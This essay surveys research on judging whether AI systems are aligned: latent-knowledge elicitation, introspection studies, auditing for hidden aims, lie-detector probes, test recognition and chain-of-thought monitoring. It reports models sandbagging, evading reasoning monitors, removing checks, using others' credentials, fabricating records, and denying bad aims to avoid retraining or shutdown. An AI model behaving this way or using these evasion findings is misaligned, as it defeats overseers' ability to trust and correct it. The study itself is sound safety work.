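Most research is read quickly, and quick readers often disagree. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers independently. Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions to accept or reject, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. For example, if each committee accepts 250 of 1,000 papers and they disagree on 250, each must have accepted 125 that the other rejected, which is half of the papers it accepted. An AI that can submit a weak paper several times could therefore get it accepted by luck.

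Reviewers may also misjudge an idea until someone tries it. For *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang recruited 43 researchers, who each spent more than 100 hours carrying out research ideas written by either experts or a language model. Reviewers had preferred the model's ideas before they were carried out. After seeing the finished projects, reviewers lowered their scores much more for the model's ideas than for the experts' ideas, and the model's lead disappeared.

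AI reviewers are much cheaper than experts. Kirgis and colleagues had their agents consult a reviewing subagent throughout the work, and in fifteen rounds it never recommended acceptance. It found many of the problems that the experts later raised, but it listed serious flaws alongside trivial ones and mostly gave a "weak reject" where the experts gave a firm one. An outside AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts. Both papers deserved rejection, so the study can't show whether the subagent could recognise good work or would have rejected any paper.

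The agents also used these reviews badly. When a reviewer criticized the basis of a paper, the agent added qualifications until the paper's claims were technically defensible, instead of starting again. People who rely on AI reviews to improve AI research could end up with papers that are carefully worded throughout but don't answer the research question.

### Adding up the evidence

People deciding whether to release a new AI will have to combine many studies, and they can reach the wrong conclusion even if every study is sound. Bowkis and colleagues describe ten papers that each give some evidence that an AI has no hidden aims. If all ten rely on the same mistaken theory of how AIs behave, together they provide little more evidence than one of them would alone.

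How much several reassuring studies lower the estimated risk can depend heavily on whether their errors are independent. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an AI is secretly unaligned, and that each study is reassuring whenever the AI is aligned and half the time when it isn't. If ten studies are independent and all reassuring, the chance that the AI is unaligned falls to about one in 4,000. If the studies always succeed or fail together, it falls only to 11%. People may not know which figure is closer to the truth, particularly if copies of one AI did all ten studies.

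In most sciences, later work eventually exposes such mistakes. Physicists believed for much of the nineteenth century that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether. They gave up the idea after experiments and a better theory counted against it, and their error did no harm in the meantime. But someone who wrongly concludes that a powerful AI is safe may release it before anyone finds the mistake.

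People could reduce the problem by having an AI pick out the few studies that matter most, but they would then be trusting the AI's choice. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having it write a small number of new studies that condense a large body of research, which would give human reviewers much less to read. People would test the new studies by checking how well a second AI can predict the original conclusions from them alone. But the new studies could pass this test and still repeat every error in the originals, because the test measures only how well they preserve the original conclusions.

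People can also measure how well they judge this sort of research by practising on questions with known answers. Bowkis and colleagues propose that one team have an AI hide errors in a collection of papers while another team, with AI help, tries to find them. A commenter on Wentworth's post, Dalcy, suggested giving an AI only what scientists knew before some past breakthrough, such as Claude Shannon's theory of information, and seeing whether it arrives at the same ideas. The judges could assess its work because they would already know the answer. Dalcy doubted that there are enough well-documented breakthroughs for this, or that success on them would carry over to new problems. As with other tests, an unaligned AI might also try its best only on the problems it recognises as old.

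## A question about the AI's own aims and knowledge

People who suspect that an AI is misleading them could ask it, "Do you intend to deceive us?" An aligned AI will truthfully say no. An unaligned AI will probably say no as well, because people might retrain it or switch it off if it said yes.

Bayes' rule shows how little they learn from this:

odds that the AI is unaligned after a "no" = odds before × (chance that an unaligned AI says "no" / chance that an aligned AI says "no")

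Suppose there is a 20% chance that the AI is unaligned, which is odds of 1 to 4. If both kinds of AI say "no" 99% of the time, the fraction is 1 and the chance stays at 20%. If an unaligned AI instead admits it 10% of the time, a "no" lowers the chance only to about 18.5%, while a "yes" raises it to 71%. Asking therefore makes sense because a confession would be worth investigating, even though a denial is only very weak evidence that the AI is aligned.

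Asking "Is there something you know about this that we would want to know?" has the same problem. It can also fail with an AI that is not trying to deceive anyone, because the AI may have learned to give the answers people expect instead of the ones its information supports.

### The diamond in the vault

In 2021 the Alignment Research Center, a research group led by Paul Christiano, named this the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, where "latent" means present in the AI but hidden from people. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains the problem with an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of machinery. One part of the AI, the predictor, predicts what the vault's camera would show if the AI took a given sequence of actions. The AI searches through many sequences and chooses one whose predicted video looks good to people.

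Some of these sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One may stop a thief, while another lets the thief tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond. Both videos look fine, but the predictor could hardly have predicted the second without working out, in some form, that someone would tamper with the camera.

To get at that information, people could add a reporter, a part that draws on the predictor's internal workings and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They would train it on cases where they are sure of the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The *direct translator* puts what the predictor has worked out into human terms. The *human simulator* works out what a person watching the video would believe, and says that. A few made-up cases show the difference:

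| What happens | What people see | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A door traps the thief | The diamond | "Still there" | "Still there" |
| The thief walks out with it | An empty stand | "Gone" | "Gone" |
| The thief tapes a photo over the lens | A photo and some tape | "Gone" | "Gone" |
| The thief feeds the camera a perfect fake | The diamond | "Gone" | "Still there" |

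People can train only on cases like the first three, where the two reporters get the same score. If people mislabel even one training case, the human simulator scores higher, because it copies their mistake. Extra cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues didn't want to rely on them, since a clever enough plan might fool every camera.

They hoped for significant progress by the end of 2022. In June 2026, Friedl, Ward and colleagues proved in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that one obvious approach, training an AI with feedback on its behaviour, can't guarantee honest answers, even if all the feedback in training is correct. The paper calls an answer honest if it is the one that the AI's own beliefs make most probable. The proof assumes that the evaluator would make mistakes on some cases outside training, and that the training method doesn't favour some AIs over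 others that perform equally well.

Their example is an AI that learns from an engineer's verdicts to label code as correct or faulty. It may learn to recognise correct code or to predict what the engineer would say, and these give different labels only when the code has faults too subtle for the engineer to notice. If the engineer makes predictable mistakes during training, any AI that gets the best possible score must be predicting the engineer's verdicts.

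The theorem shows that training may produce a dishonest AI, but not how often it will. Real training methods favour some solutions over others, and Christiano and colleagues thought it plausible that the direct translator would be more natural to learn. The theorem also does not rule out methods that look inside the AI.

A question about an AI's aims is harder than one about the diamond because it has no easy cases to train on. People can look in the vault, but they don't know whether an AI intends to deceive them unless they gave it that aim themselves. Much of the research therefore starts by giving a model an aim or a piece of knowledge, then tests whether people can uncover it.

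### Reports on planted states

A model's account of itself is useful only if the model can detect what it is describing. Researchers can test this with concept injection. While a model does an unrelated task, they add the pattern of internal activity associated with a concept, then ask the model whether it detects anything unusual. They know the right answer because they made the change, and the model can't get it from the text it is given. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models can report such changes accurately, but not consistently. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) identified internal components that affect whether a model reports a change and which location it reports.

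A less encouraging result came in November from *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), in which researchers planted a "pain state" that changed how models behaved. They could detect the state in the models' internal activity and train the models to name it without error. But without that training, the models reported it no more often than matched controls, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points. A state can thus influence a model's behavior without appearing in its self-reports, so a model with an unwanted aim might deny having it without lying.

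Other evidence is mixed. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) reports that models trained to predict their own behaviour do so better than other models can, but it also cites work tracing much of one such advantage to similarity between models. *Don't Ask* (2026) cites a finding closer to the question of aims. Models gave stable answers about their own personalities, but the answers didn't match their behaviour.

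The right answer was known for every planted state, and the models had no obvious reason to hide these states. If an aim arose by accident in training, there would be no known answer to check the model's report against, and the model might have a reason to hide the aim.

People can also compare what a model says with what it does, without planting anything in it. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) asks a model for a probability, then asks it in a separate conversation to act on the same information. Suppose the model gives each of 200 patients a 30% chance of having an infection. In the other conversation it treats 100 of them, and 50 of those turn out to have the infection, compared with 10 of the rest. Its choices then reflected knowledge about who was infected that its stated probabilities left out.

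On ordinary questions, the best models seem to hold back little. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) estimated models' beliefs from many of their responses. For the best models, a single stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of that estimate. Weaker models did much worse. The method checks against real outcomes, so it is suitable for knowledge that nobody planted in the model. But a deceptive model, like the AI with the false story about the dam, could keep its actions consistent with its words until the outcome mattered to it.

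### Searching for a planted aim

In an auditing game, one team gives a model a hidden aim and other teams try to discover it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran one for *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They trained a model to do whatever it believed the scoring systems used in AI training would reward, even when users wouldn't want it. Four teams then investigated the model without being told its aim. Three found it using the training data, the model's internal activity and its behaviour, but the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not.

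In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained some of five models to sandbag, or underperform on purpose under certain conditions, and another team couldn't reliably tell them from the ordinary ones. So auditors may find an odd preference that affects many answers and still miss a model that imitates a weaker model.

Newer tools make a model's internal activity easier to search. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe a piece of internal activity in words and a second copy to rebuild the activity from the description. A description that leaves out too much makes the rebuilding worse, so training favours informative ones. AI auditors with this tool did better than those without it at investigating a model made misaligned on purpose, and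 could succeed without seeing its training data. However, the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or readable, so the researchers checked their main findings by other methods.

A team that planted an aim in a model can tell auditors whether they found it. Nobody can do that for an ordinary model, so an audit that finds nothing leaves open whether the model has a hidden aim. Auditors can still discover bad conduct that nobody planted, because the model's actions leave a record. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), OpenAI's auditing agents found models that used other people's credentials, removed checks that were in their way, and fabricated records without telling the user. These findings establish what the models did but not why, since a model that is too eager to finish its task might do the same things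 as one with a hidden aim.

### Lie detectors

Another approach is to ask the question but examine the model's internal activity instead of the words of its answer. A probe is a small program that learns to tell lies from honest answers using this activity. *Did you lie?* (2026) describes a probe that reads the activity as the model answers a follow-up question about whether it has just lied.

To train the probe, researchers asked models which country a famous city is in. They told the models to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then deny it. Because models that lied sometimes confessed and sometimes denied it, the probe couldn't succeed just by detecting whether a model admitted lying. The researchers kept only questions the model could answer correctly under normal instructions, so that its false answers were not simply mistakes.

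Such detectors can do very well on lies told on instruction and still miss most spontaneous ones. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.94 for a detector on a small Llama model and 0.98 for a larger one. AUC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen honest answer, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But these figures combined instructed and spontaneous lies, and the detectors flagged only 9% of the spontaneous lies for the small model and 2% for the larger one.

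This is the most relevant lie-detection result, because an unaligned AI wouldn't need anyone to tell it to lie. A detector trained on instructed lies may partly be detecting the instruction. If an AI told 100 lies of its own accord and the detector caught 2, people who relied on the detector would believe the other 98.

Even a detector with a high AUC may have to miss many lies to avoid constant false alarms. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested one with an AUC of 0.979 on AI agents that falsified information while using software tools. The detector caught 56.8% of the runs with falsification when it raised false alarms on 2% of ordinary steps, but 18.9% when it raised them on 1%. At the 2% rate, an agent that takes 10,000 honest steps a day would set off 200 false alarms. The detector also read the activity of a different model as it processed a record of the agent's work, so it was assessing the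 record rather than observing the agent's own thoughts. The test used another AI's judgements of the records as the correct answers, and those judgements may be wrong about the best-hidden cases.

*Telling FIBS* (2026) reports better results on sabotage, with probes detecting it effectively and also catching deception that models don't mention in their written reasoning. But it cites a 2026 study in which probes were ineffective on a model with a hidden goal. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) argues for separate probes for different kinds of deception.

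### Models that recognise a test

Audits and lie detectors are most informative if the model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, reported that the rate at which a model mentioned in its reasoning that it was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% in one training run. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that covert misbehaviour increased when the researchers removed such mentions from the reasoning and decreased when they added some.

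Passing a long series of tests can be little evidence that an AI is aligned if the AI can recognise tests. Suppose an unaligned AI has a one-in-ten chance of misbehaving in each test that it mistakes for real use, and never misbehaves in a test that it recognises. Its chance of passing 100 tests is about one in 38,000 if it recognises none of them, but about 35% if it recognises 90.

Counting how often models mention a test gives only a minimum for how often they recognise one. When Anthropic examined Claude Opus 4.6 with the tool that turns internal activity into text, signs of test recognition appeared more than 5% of the time in 10 of 16 evaluations. The rate at which the model said it recognised a test stayed near zero in most of them, The Decoder reports. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic has since warned that its models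 may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

Recognising a test doesn't prove that a model has bad aims. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* describes an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising a test. The model sometimes misbehaved more, but it still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models. Anthropic suspected that noticing a test reminded the model of its ethical principles. That explanation would be fairly innocent, but the test results would still be too favourable.

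Tests can also make models look worse than they are in real use. In November 2026 OpenAI compared six models' behaviour in a test of whether they respect warnings with their behaviour in similar real work. The models mentioned being tested in 57.0–83.7% of the test cases and 4.6–23.5% of the real ones, and did worse in the test by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The difference seems to have come from what they thought the test was for. They respected the warning in 61.3% of attempts when they guessed the purpose correctly, but in only 22.8% when they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions. Infobae notes that the test and real cases matched only approximately.

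Claude Fable 5.2, a newer model from Anthropic, seems to cheat much less when told that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a task saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on one artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

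### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers use other AI systems to check this text for signs of trouble. The text has been one of the best sources of evidence about aims that nobody planted, because a model may write down a bad plan before carrying it out. But it is useful only as long as the model needs to write its plans down and doesn't tailor the text to its readers.

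Both conditions have weakened. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information. When researchers instructed it to avoid detection, it could underperform on purpose without the monitors noticing and sometimes got sabotage past them. Astra also needs less written reasoning. According to Transformer, the UK's AI Security Institute found that it could solve, without writing any reasoning, mathematics problems that take a human expert about half an hour.

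OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which people told the model to evade monitoring. It saw no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking reasoning. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This is evidence of better conduct, but it would be more reassuring if Astra rarely recognised tests and were easy to monitor. Apollo, which tested Astra before its release, concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its own tests "do not provide substantial evidence" either way. Six days after the release, OpenAI added to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

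The trend appears in more than one test and more than one release. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several of the properties that allow AI systems to be monitored are weakening. When GPT-6 Astra launched, OpenAI's chief scientist said that the company would stop scaling up its models if monitoring got worse "beyond a certain level", though Transformer pointed out that it was unclear what that level was. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra. According to the company's own account, relayed by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model shows more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, and in some tests it is better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning.
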